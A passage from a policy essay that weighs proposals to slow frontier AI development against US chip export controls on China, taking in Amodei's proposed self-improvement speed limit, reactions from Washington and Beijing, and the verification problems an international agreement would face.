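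To gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants, the United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is the goal Anthropic set in *2028*. This is a better reason for the goal than the one the paper gave in May. The formula is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese laboratories learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it. 80,000 Hours thinks China's dependence on American help should make people less afraid of a slowdown.

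In November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for research on the next one. This might delay progress by less than the full wait, since researchers could keep using the older model.

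Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety work. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it put general releases of new frontier models on hold. These steps are evidence that Amodei is sincere about slowing down, but they do little to slow the country because competitors can continue. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei argues for a law for this reason, though critics reply that the leading companies would help to write it and that smaller ones would struggle to comply.

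This argument for chip controls requires a real American lead, though not a decisive one, and American companies that use the time well. It also depends on what a Chinese lead would mean. If China would gain little from being a year ahead, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead and accept second place for a while. Amodei rules this out because he thinks a leading China could dominate the democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones. His case for caution therefore relies partly on the same idea as the case for racing, that a lead could be decisive. His second reason, that Chinese laboratories would be less careful, would still apply if no country could dominate the others.

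### The answers from Washington and Beijing

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay within a day, but President Trump did not. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which he said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that he called fear of AI a "hoax". Later that month, though, he accepted some oversight. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments for AI companies, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

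Trump's refusal is a serious problem for this defence of the controls. If Washington denies China chips without asking American companies to slow down, the controls support a race. Rendall and colleagues had warned that a government has to want to use a lead for safety. The companies could slow down together without the president, but competition law may stop them from agreeing on limits, which is one reason Amodei wants government support. Congress is not obviously keener to slow down. At the Huang hearing, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and spoke of preserving American "dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

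China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a personal blog post as White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

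Xiang's complaint is fair. Amodei would presumably reply that a careful leader is safer than a close race. But Beijing can't easily tell whether Americans mean to use a lead for safety or against China. If Amodei is right that a Chinese lead could allow China to dominate the democracies, Chinese officials can reasonably fear that an American lead could allow the democracies to dominate China. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming lead could look to China like a "closing window" for action, and Katzke and Futerman had the same worry.

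### Whether chip controls help or prevent an agreement

Amodei's essay describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on self-improvement. He compares it with the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, thinks the comparison fails because satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. He prefers the precedent of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. By that standard, an agreement on AI should start with something other countries can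 see. Large groups of chips are fairly visible, and the November rule makes suppliers and data centres keep records of who uses them. Inspectors would want much the same information, though the United States does not currently collect it for China's use.

Sinha also uses a mathematical model from researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In the model, two countries decide whether to race or pause. Their choice depends on how far one is ahead of the other, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up, which Sinha thinks is what Amodei expects. According to Sinha, greater fear of a catastrophe on the follower's side ends this situation in the model, but a smaller supply of chips does not.

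That is a good argument for sharing evidence of danger with China, a proposal that Sinha says gets one sentence in the essay, while chips get three paragraphs. It is weaker evidence about chip controls, because the model, as he describes it, includes chips only indirectly, through the gap between the countries. A more direct result is that a bigger prize leaves less room for agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If both governments come to believe that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, each will find it harder to trust the other to hold back.

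Chip controls could still make a deal more attractive to Beijing. A country with fewer chips has less chance of winning a race, so it gives up less by agreeing not to race. But if both countries stopped where they were, China would remain behind, and its leaders would want something in return. Access to chips is the obvious thing to offer, as in Miles Brundage's proposal.

Limited cooperation has gone ahead despite the controls. In September the White House announced steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. IFP, which supports tight controls, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. A speed limit would require much more of both countries than these modest measures. Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out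 the most valuable concession the United States could offer.
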